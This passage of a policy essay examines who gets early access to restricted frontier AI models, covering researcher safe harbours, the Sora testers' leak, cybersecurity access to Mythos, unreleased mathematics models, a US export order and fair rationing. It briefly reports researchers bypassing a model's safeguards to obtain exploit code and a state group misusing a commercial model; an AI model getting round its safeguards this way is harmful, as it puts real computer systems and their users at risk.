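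Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. A technical one would stop companies from suspending these researchers' accounts, or at least give the researchers a fair appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied films and other protected work.

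A safe harbour avoids the problem of allocation because it protects anyone who follows the rules, whether or not they know somebody at the company. It also delays judgement until there is a record of what the researcher did. But it works only for models that researchers can already use, so anyone who wants to study an unreleased model still needs an invitation.

Stanford HAI, summarising the paper, said that none of the seven developers it examined offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had already widened its legal safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft. No newer comparison of the seven companies seems to exist. The biggest improvements since 2024 have gone to a few established evaluators, while researchers without connections who want to study an unreleased model have little more to apply for than they did then.

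### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Nardo's essay is mainly about using models for research. It argues that outside safety researchers could soon fall far behind developers' own staff:

1. Much important safety work happens outside the leading developer.
2. AI models will do a growing share of that work.
3. Developers' staff will have the best models months before outsiders do, if outsiders get them at all.
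4. If AI progress accelerates, a delay of the same length will put outsiders further and further behind.
5. So outsiders will have the least influence when their work matters most.

The claim about delay depends on how fast AI improves. If models doubled researchers' speed every six months, staff with a three-month lead would always work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. If the doublings came faster and faster, the same three months would be worth more each time. Nardo illustrates this with rough figures from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, for the speed of software research:

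| Date in the forecast | Speed-up from the best internal model | Speed-up from the best model of three months earlier | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 times |

Nardo expects these figures to overstate the gap, since outsiders do many things besides writing software. The figures also depend on the forecast being accurate. But they show why a delay that seems harmless now might become harmful later.

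Another participant in the discussion argued that developers' own safety staff have a reason to care about outside access. Only one company will be in the lead at the critical time, so most people now doing safety work at frontier developers will be outside it. Even at the leading company, management may restrict the best model to a small group.

Nardo thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last on general sale. Anthropic has released two more generations of Fable since then, but in November it paused general releases. If its staff keep using new models during the pause, the gap between those models and the ones on general sale will grow until the pause ends.

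One objection to closing the gap is that outsiders might leak secrets or let someone steal a model. The risk is real, since a contractor was involved when outsiders got into Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them. They suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, and logging their activity. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce working on such protections. A developer that already trusts thousands of employees with a model doesn't add much risk by admitting a few dozen carefully chosen researchers.

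Cost is a bigger obstacle to using models than to studying them. Nardo thinks philanthropists could pay for outsiders' computing if developers provided it at cost. But funding can't immediately increase the supply of chips, so during a shortage outsiders would compete for computing with customers and the developer's own research. For evaluators, computing may be less scarce than the time of the employees who have to support them. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

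The hardest objection concerns who counts as a safety researcher. Nardo's deliberately broad list includes METR and academic labs, but also grant-makers, forecasters and people working on brain uploading. A developer could defend giving early access to some of these, but would struggle to justify giving it to all of them while refusing a cancer laboratory. Good intentions are also easy to claim, and some safety research makes models more capable. Nardo concedes that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit.

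Judging projects instead of people would help. An applicant who wants to test whether a model hides its abilities can explain what they will measure, why the public version isn't enough, and who will see the results. Someone who wants a faster assistant for safety work has a weaker claim to a scarce place, because a public model is often a reasonable substitute. Their claim would be stronger if the gap between public and unreleased models became nearly as large as Nardo fears.

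### An independent body to choose researchers

Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities, non-profits or a public body choose which researchers get access. Each partner would receive its own access keys, give them to the researchers it chose, and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media by acting as a trusted intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

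Having an intermediary decide who gets access would weaken the link between what researchers publish and whether they get access again. The conflict of interest would remain if the developer could pick a friendly intermediary or drop a difficult one. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger and propose that the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the intermediaries. An intermediary that served several developers without being funded by them would be harder to pressure.

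The independent body should choose researchers first, and the developer should then be able to object only on security grounds it has published in advance. When Janssen rationed its cancer drug, the company screened requests before the outside committee saw them. If an AI developer did the same with researchers, it could remove its critics before anyone else knew they had applied. The independent body could report how many objections it received and how many it thought were justified.

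An independent body could still favour the well connected. Its reviewers would probably be senior academics who know many of the applicants, and they might feel safest choosing famous laboratories. Removing names from proposals in the first round would help, as would reserving some places for people who have never had access.

For formal evaluations before a launch, the body could draw the evaluator by lot from a list of qualified organisations. The developer then couldn't choose a lenient one, and evaluators would have no reason to please the developer in the hope of being chosen again. However, METR has learned a lot about Anthropic over several reviews, and a newcomer would need weeks to catch up. To keep that kind of knowledge, a developer could retain its long-term evaluator and add a second one drawn by lot. If the newcomer found a serious problem that the regular evaluator had missed,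 that would be a reason to recheck the earlier clean reports.

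## What early users give and what they gain

Besides paying for a model, early users often test it and tell the developer where it fails, and they may let the developer use their names at the launch. In return, they get to use the model before their competitors can, and they gain some prestige.

The exchange is fair if early users get enough for what they give and don't gain an unjustified advantage over everyone else. A developer exploits early users when it takes a lot from them and gives little back. It privileges them when access gives them a bigger lead over competitors than the scheme's purpose requires. A company that repairs its software early will be safer than its rivals for a while, but that advantage is an unavoidable result of the repair.

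A head start is a cheap way for a developer to reward testers because other people bear most of the cost. Suppose an illustrator spends 60 hours testing an unreleased image model, time that would normally earn $3,000. The testing and publicity are worth $10,000 to the developer, which in return gives the illustrator free use of the model, worth $500. The illustrator also wins $4,000 of commissions that would otherwise have gone to illustrators who don't have the model yet. The illustrator ends up $1,500 better off, so accepting makes sense. But the developer gave only $500 for $10,000 of help, and the other $4,000 came from rival illustrators who never agreed to the arrangement.

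### The Sora protest of 2024

In November 2024, hundreds of artists were testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator. On 26 November, some of them posted a way for anyone to use it, along with an open letter. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that OpenAI, which still controlled the model's files, quickly shut off access.

In their letter, the artists complained about both pay and publicity. They put the number of testers at about 300, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*, and said they weren't against AI. They objected to giving a company worth $150 billion "unpaid labor through bug testing, feedback, and experimental work", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*. A few testers would have their films screened through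 a competition, for what the letter called minimal compensation. The artists also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before a tester could share it, according to Artnet News' *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter*. They called this "art washing", because OpenAI was using them to tell the world that Sora was good for artists.

OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that testers didn't have to give feedback or even use the tool. It said hundreds of artists had helped it choose features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting artists through grants and events. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said it required only that artists use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details.

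It isn't much of a defence that the work was voluntary, since people often agree to bad deals. OpenAI's point about feedback is a better one, because an artist who used Sora for their own films and reported nothing got an expensive tool for free. The complaint about pay is therefore strongest for artists who did a lot of testing, perhaps hoping to win the competition. OpenAI could easily have paid them, since 20 hours' work from each of 300 testers at $50 an hour would have cost $300,000.

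Paying the artists wouldn't have settled the complaint about publicity, because if OpenAI approved every video, the public saw only work that the company was willing to show. OpenAI may have needed to stop testers from sharing harmful or deceptive videos, but that isn't a reason to control what they say about the tool. It would be fairer to pay artists for specific testing tasks and leave them free to criticise the model after launch.

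OpenAI may have changed its terms for artists since then, so the protest is better evidence about 2024 than about current practice. Some commercial testers have had a better deal. Harvey and bolt.new gave Anthropic testing and publicity before the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, but they also got time to prepare their own products for launch day.

The protest also shows that resentment among early users can be a security risk. The artists chose to give away their legitimate access to a video generator, which let people make free clips for an afternoon. A Mythos user who did the same could help criminals break into computer systems.

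### Kingmakers in cybersecurity

The main complaint about access to Claude Mythos Preview came from organisations that couldn't get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. According to *Release tension* (2026), JPMorganChase was the only bank on the initial list, and within days the board of an Asian bank had called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join.

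Lobbying on this scale shows that firms expected access to be valuable. It does not show that those with access gained unfairly, which depends on how they used the model. A bank that uses it to repair its own systems takes little business from other banks, but a company that sells security products can use it to win customers from its rivals.

Axios left open whether firms with access would build products that others couldn't match. In August, Anthropic invited other security companies to register interest in adding Mythos 5 to their products. By then, many of Anthropic's partners had built security products on Claude Opus, and a company that joined Project Glasswing at the start had been using Mythos models for more than four months. This makes an unfair advantage plausible, but it would take sales figures to show that partners won business because of it.

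Developers profit from this arrangement as well. As Axios pointed out, restricting access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers while selling them to approved customers, at a time when both companies are considering selling shares to the public. Exclusivity also makes the product more desirable. A developer that chooses its customers has an incentive to choose the biggest spenders, though none of this proves that the safety reasons are false. The developer could make favouritism easier to detect by publishing its acceptance rates for existing large customers and for similar applicants who have never bought from it.

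### Prices and credits

Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview, though Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for them and additional participants. It also pledged to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Suppose a thorough check of a large program takes 200 million tokens of input and 20 million of output. At those prices it would cost $7,500, compared with $2,400 at the price of Mythos 5.2. A volunteer project with $5,000 a year for security couldn't have afforded one check in April, but by November it could have afforded two, with $200 left for all its other security work. Either price would be trivial for a large bank.

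The $100 million in credits would pay for more than 13,000 such checks at the original price, but not for the work each check creates. If a check turned up 20 possible flaws and each took a volunteer three hours to investigate and repair, the project would need 60 hours of unpaid work. Cash can pay for that time, but Anthropic pledged only $4 million in donations, or $1 for every $25 in credits. That would pay 40 maintainers $100,000 each for a year.

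On its Glasswing page, Anthropic doesn't reserve any of the $100 million in credits for organisations that couldn't otherwise pay. If the more than 200 companies and governments that had access by June shared the credits equally, each would get up to $500,000, including some of the richest companies in the world. Charging the richest companies full price would leave more credits for the others.

Anthropic's later $35 million fund for open-source security is better targeted, but it too provides credits, even though Anthropic acknowledged that volunteers and non-profit foundations may lack the staff to defend their projects. The fund is also starting with a few large pilot grants to learn what works. That is a reasonable experiment, but a foundation with paid staff can manage a large grant much more easily than two volunteers can.

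Volunteers may also be doing unpaid work for Anthropic. When the maintainers of curl reject a report from Claude as mistaken, they do work that Anthropic would otherwise have to pay a reviewer to do, and the company learns where its model goes wrong. They resemble the Sora testers in this, except that they may not have applied for access. Anthropic could pay maintainers a fee for each report they assess, whether or not the flaw is real. This would compensate them for their time and give Anthropic a reason to send fewer bad reports.

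### Unreleased models in mathematics

In mathematics, developers' own staff have had the biggest head start. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had also made a major improvement on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

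Nardo guesses in *Model access for third-parties* that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. OpenAI's model resolved those problems less than four weeks after its training began. A mathematician who had spent years on one of them would have lost the chance to solve it first long before getting a comparable model.

An earlier contest, First Proof, gives a rough measure of the gap. The best public models had solved two of its ten problems in the organisers' own tests. Outside groups that combined several models solved only one more, while Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Unreleased models may explain the difference, but the companies may also have had more computing power or used their models more skilfully.

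Mathematicians have objected to this inequality. After OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, nine prominent mathematicians formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) contains the group's recommendations, which drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community. The first was that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Capucci (2026) summarised another point, that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. In *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, Alonso (2026) understood the aim as preventing a hierarchy in world science.

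A week later, OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematical work. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM (2026)) called this "a demonstration of power" and said OpenAI had ignored the group's central request.

Seeing a result early can also give people a head start. In late October, OpenAI was holding back another result and had asked certain scientists to lead the work on it. OpenAI had said it was waiting for a version of the proof that a computer could check. In a statement posted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the advisory group replied that understanding should develop "with everyone given the same access". The group saw no scientific reason for further delay, since the computer-checkable version was now complete.

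Access is unequal outside the companies too. Some mathematicians have access to frontier models and others don't, and the models are much better at some problems than others. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, a mathematician's blog post (tasmin), describes the result as "vast inequities" between people in different research areas.

EconoTimes' *Nadim Kobeissi Flags Access Gap in Advanced AI Research* reported a different concern. Kobeissi, a cryptographer, said that researchers without the tools behind recent results may struggle to verify them. One of his examples, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with Claude, doesn't support this very well, because a computer had verified the proof and outsiders can repeat that check without Claude. But they can't easily check how much help the model needed or how often it failed on similar problems.

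András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that anyone who wants to keep AI away from certain problems should explain how the public would benefit. Few people would accept a delay to a cancer cure so that researchers could enjoy finding it themselves. This is a good argument against asking companies to stop, because everyone can study a proof once it is public, but it doesn't justify unequal access. If discoveries benefit the public, that is a reason to give more mathematicians the best models.

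Mathematicians could also make a head start less valuable. In October, 32 of them met at Harvard to discuss their field's future. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians stop placing primary value on being first to prove a result, especially when AI can prove it with little human work. Departments would give more credit for explaining proofs clearly and asking new questions. This should help young researchers without the best models, though better models may soon give their users an advantage in those tasks too.

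### Duties on early users

Developers could require early users to help the people still waiting for access, most usefully by sharing what they learn. Anthropic promised to share what it learned from Glasswing with the rest of the industry, but partners know things that Anthropic doesn't, such as which repairs took longest and which of the model's suggestions failed. They could report these lessons without describing any flaw that attackers could still use. Without such a requirement, a company has little reason to tell its rivals how to get better results from the model.

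Requiring early users to disclose their access would help outsiders judge their achievements. If a security firm advertises that it found 300 flaws, its customers should know whether to credit its staff or a model that its competitors couldn't use. AGMAI asks AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost with each mathematical result. When they release many results at once, they should also say how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. Early users could publish similar information with their own results, leaving out any prompts that would help attackers. This would be safer than publishing a list of everyone with access, which thieves could use to choose accounts to target.

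It would be much harder to stop early users from using the head start against their rivals. When a security company uses Mythos to build a better product, it may both take customers from a competitor and protect hospitals. A ban would prevent both, and it would be difficult to enforce because employees can't forget what they learned from the model when they return to their ordinary work.

Narrower rules would be more practical. An early user that finds a flaw in a rival's product should have to report it privately and keep it out of advertising until the rival has had time to fix it. For security products, the developer could let every qualified company start building on the model on the same day, even if some had already been using it to repair their own systems. For ordinary commercial products, the developer could forbid early users to sell anything built on the model until the public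 can use it. Early users would still have a few days' more practice than their rivals, but they could not win customers by using a model that nobody else could buy.

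## Access across national borders

Early access can divide countries as well as companies. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, no matter how secure they were or how much they needed the models. Whether nationality is a fair or safe reason to exclude someone depends on three claims that are easy to run together:

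- A government may put its own country's security first.
- A citizen of another country is more likely to misuse or leak a model.
- Allied countries run the same software, so they need to protect it too.

Someone could accept that governments may favour their own citizens and still doubt that foreigners are riskier. The claim about shared software is a reason to give some foreigners access. The June order provides some evidence on all three claims.

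### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had launched both models three days before the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit it. After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models.

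The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees there. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls a worldwide rule on these grounds "without precedent". The military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited applies to particular countries, and the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely isn't an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

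Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). GovConWire reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, also lost access.

The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, the older model that Project Glasswing's first partners used. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept their access, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. ENISA probably lost a promised place more than a tool it was already using. Anthropic had only just decided to admit it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), and the two sides then spent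 months negotiating the terms. Timing may therefore explain part of the difference, since organisations that joined in April already had a model that the order didn't cover.

On 26 June, a letter from Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), also exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report them and work with the government on future releases. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

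Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations. Glasswing's foreign partners still had to wait, even though the export controls no longer applied.

### Putting a country's own security first

Governments exist largely to protect their own people, so some favouritism is reasonable. If an American and a Canadian water company are equally good candidates for the last place in a programme, the US government can fairly prefer the American one. Shutting out foreigners is harder to justify when it doesn't free a place for an American. Fable was on general sale, so the June order freed no places and had to be justified on the grounds that it made Americans safer.

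The restrictions on Fable probably denied Chinese intelligence little that Amazon's technique could have provided. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, every one it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

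The government knew less on 12 June than two weeks later, and could reasonably have wanted to stop the release until it understood the extent of the bypass. But an American criminal could have used the same bypass, so that concern was a reason to suspend access for everyone. Fear of Chinese or Russian intelligence services was a reason to block users linked to them. Neither concern justifies cutting off a software tester in Canada while one in Ohio keeps access.

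A developer can't simply adopt a government's reasons for favouring its own country. Anthropic has to obey export law, but it sells to customers around the world. If it ranks American hospitals above foreign ones when no law requires this, it needs its own reason, such as being better able to verify the American ones.

### Whether foreigners are a greater risk

Nationality can be relevant to risk. A government may force a company on its territory to hand over access, or threaten an employee's relatives. But a government's power over a company depends mostly on where the company operates and who owns it. A hospital in Chicago doesn't come under Chinese law because it employs a Chinese citizen, but an American firm's office in Moscow has to follow Russian law.

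The Commerce Department came close to accepting this in its 26 June letter, which let foreign employees of approved institutions use Mythos 5. Either it thought the employers' checks were good enough, or it found separating staff by nationality impractical. Semafor also reported US concern about Glasswing partners with close links to China, apparently referring to a South Korean telecoms company. Such links, if real, were a reason to exclude that company, but not other South Korean institutions such as hospitals.

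Fortune traced the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April partly to a contractor. A citizens-only rule would have blocked that route only if the contractor was foreign, so the incident doesn't settle whether access should be limited to citizens.

Even if foreigners are riskier on average, excluding them may be a poor way to reduce the risk. Suppose a programme has 800 American users and 200 foreign ones, and each American has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak and each foreigner a 0.2% chance. The expected number of leaks is 0.8 from Americans and 0.4 from foreigners, so excluding every foreigner would prevent a third of them. A security measure that halved everyone's risk, perhaps by allowing access only from company-managed devices, would prevent half without excluding anyone. Excluding foreigners would prevent more leaks than the security measure only if they were more than four times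 as risky as Americans.

The developer could also exclude 200 people after putting the security measure in place, but this would prevent only another 0.2 expected leaks. It would also require the developer to find out every user's nationality, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies as a burden for both developers and their customers.

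### Software that crosses borders

The claim about shared software is the best supported of the three. Hospitals in Lyon and Ohio may run the same version of Windows, so a flaw in it would endanger both. According to Anthropic, most of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own.

Excluding foreigners from pre-release access can make Americans less safe. For example, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, is Swedish. An order that keeps him from checking curl with the best model also leaves curl's American users less protected.

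Shared software doesn't justify giving every ally pre-release access. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a French hospital can install the fix without using Mythos. Foreign organisations have a stronger claim if they maintain software that many countries use, or run systems that nobody in the US is likely to check, such as a national tax system or railway signals.

The argument also applies beyond allies, because hospitals in Kenya and Indonesia run Windows too. An alliance may give the US government more reason to trust a country, but it doesn't change how much the country needs protection.

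### Who has access outside the United States

The developers have published little about which countries their restricted programmes cover.

| Programme | Countries covered, where published |
|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | The 11 named launch partners were all based in the US |
| Project Glasswing, June expansion | More than 15 countries, which Anthropic didn't name |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | US institutions, including their foreign employees |
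| Mythos 5, by September | Also the EU, through ENISA |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted organisations; no countries named on the product page |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | US business customers at first; the academic route is for US universities |

Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026), relaying unnamed sources, names some participants in the June expansion: NATO, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Being included in the expansion didn't guarantee prompt access to Mythos 5, because the export order came ten days after Anthropic announced it.

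The best-documented case is that of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA could use Mythos only for defence and didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos, reportedly didn't have 5.1 either.

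Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and it is unclear whether ENISA or the British institute has access to it. Foreign organisations may be able to apply through Anthropic's verification programmes, but the US government helps review applications for the least restricted cyber tier. It therefore still has some say over foreign access, even without an export order.

Less is known about banks outside the US. In April, the board of one Asian bank wanted to know how to join Glasswing. CPO Magazine reported that European banks were told at a meeting to drastically increase their security spending, which was sensible advice but couldn't get them into Glasswing. The number of non-US banks that have gained access since then is not public.

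Nothing published shows how many organisations in lower-income countries have applied for access or received it. The foreign participants named in news reports come mostly from rich countries, though some lower-income countries may be among those Anthropic didn't name. The company said in June that it intended to extend its geographical reach much further.

### The equity objection

Critics of national limits can argue as follows:

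1. Rich and poor countries run much of the same software and face many of the same attackers.
2. Organisations in a few countries can use the strongest models to find and repair flaws.
3. Countries without those models have local systems that nobody is checking, and they are often slower to install repairs.
4. So they bear much of the risk that these models create, without the best tool for reducing it.

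RUSI warns of a widening gap between AI "haves and have-nots". Leicht fears that countries with frontier models could become much wealthier and safer than those without.

The security argument against wider access is that each new organisation adds some risk of a leak, and a leak would hurt everyone, including people in the countries asking for access. Poorer countries might suffer most, because they have fewer people to respond to attacks. They also benefit when others fix the software they use.

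That last point is true only if they install the patches in time. Suppose again that attackers have a 20% chance of finding a flaw on their own, and an 80% chance of learning about it once a patch is out. In a country where 90% of organisations install the patch before attacks begin, the average organisation's chance of being exposed falls from 20% to 8%. In a country where only 40% install it in time, the chance rises from 20% to 48%.

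Giving the second country Mythos wouldn't solve this problem, because its organisations would still be slow to install patches. The country needs technicians, newer equipment and advance warning. The equity objection is therefore a strong argument that countries with access owe help to those without, but that help often doesn't have to be an account with loosened safeguards. The case for direct access is stronger when a country has important software of its own and people who can use the model safely.

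### Agreements among allies

Leicht suggests that US allies offer American companies cheap energy and other favourable terms for building data centres, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A company that broke the agreement could be left with an expensive data centre that has no electricity. If the US government tried to restrict access, the companies with money at stake would lobby against the restrictions.

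This might work for a country with spare electricity and capital, but it would do little for a poor country with neither, so it rewards bargaining power rather than need. A company also can't promise to ignore an export order. In June, a foreign hospital that had a contract with Anthropic could at best have claimed compensation, and the model would still have stayed off.

An agreement between governments would deal with that problem more directly. The US could promise to warn its allies before a cut-off and to exempt named hospitals, utilities and security agencies unless it had evidence against them. In return, allies could accept common security rules and inspections. The US would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, so the agreement should require it to explain the emergency to the allies' security agencies and review the cut-off within days.

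### Access through national agencies

ENISA's arrangement suggests that a developer could give access to one agency, which would check software on behalf of hundreds of hospitals. This would take less work than vetting every hospital, and the developer could vet the agency more thoroughly. Fewer people would have direct access, and hospitals without security staff could still benefit. Countries too small to run such an agency could share a regional one.

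The agency has to be willing to report what it finds. Leicht points out that an intelligence service such as the NSA might prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it against adversaries. A developer should therefore favour civilian agencies with a duty to report flaws to whoever can fix them. A defence-only condition like ENISA's helps, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an agency was keeping a few flaws secret.

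An agency also needs reasonably current models and enough staff to act on the results. When ENISA was just starting to test Mythos 5, a newer version was already in use elsewhere. Techzine reports that the European Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. ENISA will always be testing old models on that platform if it has to negotiate for months over each new one.

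### Shared patches

Another advantage of sharing results instead of access across borders is that a repair keeps working even if the US government later cuts off the model. Access can end overnight, as it did for Fable's users.

Anthropic's code-scanning tool could check a government's own software, but Anthropic bills by usage, so a poorer government might not be able to afford the scans. It might also refuse to send its tax system's code to an American company. Developers could pay trusted local or regional organisations to run the scans, and aid agencies could pay technicians to install the repairs. For most small hospitals and utilities in lower-income countries, this funding is likely to do more good per dollar than a place in a restricted programme.

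### Openly downloadable models

A country that downloads a model can keep using it whatever the US government decides. The State of AI reported that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited the June shutdown as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology. RUSI describes regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. Chinese companies also offer alternatives to American models. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

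Open models are already good enough for a lot of defensive work. RUSI finds that some are approaching frontier performance in tests of cyber skills, though closed models remain better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit flaws. Results also depend on the tools and skills of the people using the model. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own custom software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Defenders with good tools and skilled staff could likewise get more from a second-best model than an unprepared team would get from Mythos.

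However, attackers can also download open models, so relying on them gives defenders no head start. Running a large one also takes chips and engineers that many lower-income countries lack. A country that depends on Chinese companies for new versions has replaced one foreign supplier with another, though it can keep the versions it already has. Open models make most sense as a reserve. A national agency that normally uses a restricted American model could keep an open one running alongside it, and practise with it often enough to switch on the day an export order cuts off the American one.

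## Who should decide, and by what procedure

Suppose a developer has one place left, and the applicants are the maintainer of software that a billion people use and a hospital group that criminals attack every day. People who care most about total benefit will probably favour the maintainer, while people who give priority to need may favour the hospitals. The two sides could agree on every fact about the applicants and still disagree about who should get the place.

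The developer has to choose anyway, so it matters whether the applicant it turns down has good reason to accept the result. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes a right decision, which is morally correct, from a legitimate one, which is made in an appropriate way by someone with the authority to decide. A person who thinks a defendant is guilty can still accept "not guilty" as the legitimate verdict of a fair trial. Likewise, the hospital group could accept that it had a fair hearing even if it thinks the developer chose wrongly.

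### Four conditions for fair rationing

The best-known account of fair procedure in rationing comes from health care. According to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed it in a 1997 article about health insurers. Many insurers, like AI developers, are private companies that have to refuse people things they badly want. *Does accountability for reasonableness work* explains Daniels and Sabin's premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles.

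They set four conditions, which Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, summarises:

- Publicity: the organisation states its decisions and its reasons openly.
- Relevance: its reasons are ones that people who are willing to justify their own views to others can accept as relevant.
- Revision and appeals: people have a way to challenge decisions.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the organisation keeps to the rest.

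Whoever decides on access to a restricted model should consider how many people depend on an applicant's software, but not how much the applicant spends with the developer. The conditions also depend on each other. An applicant who doesn't know why it was rejected can't write a useful appeal, and published reasons may be a pretext if nobody checks them.

The main objection is that the relevance condition allows too many considerations. Badano's example is Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for new drugs. NICE mainly compares a drug's cost with the health it produces. When a drug looks like poor value, NICE can also consider how severe the disease is, how innovative the drug is, and whether the patients are children, disadvantaged or near the end of life. All of these are relevant, but NICE has no explicit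 rule for weighing them against each other, so its decision-makers rely on intuition. Badano argues that vested interests and habit can then influence the result unnoticed, because nobody can fully explain an intuition to others.

The same thing could easily happen with AI models. In this invented example, a developer scores two applicants from 0 to 10 on two relevant criteria:

| Applicant | People protected | Need | Total if people protected counts for 70% | Total if each counts for 50% |
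|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Supplier to rural hospitals | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

If the developer wanted to please the bank, it could read the applications, settle on 70%, and defend the result using only relevant reasons. Publishing the weights before applications open would prevent this, but the developer would still know its big customers and could guess which weights would suit them. Someone outside the company should therefore help set the weights.

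Other critics doubt that procedure can settle as much as Daniels hoped. *The ethical canary* (Charlton and colleagues, 2024) points out that people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, argues that Daniels is unclear about what standard of fairness the process meets and that the conditions need more detail. These are good reasons to treat the four conditions as a minimum. Refused applicants have little reason to accept the result of a scheme that fails them, but even a scheme that meets them could favour the wrong people.

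### The June order

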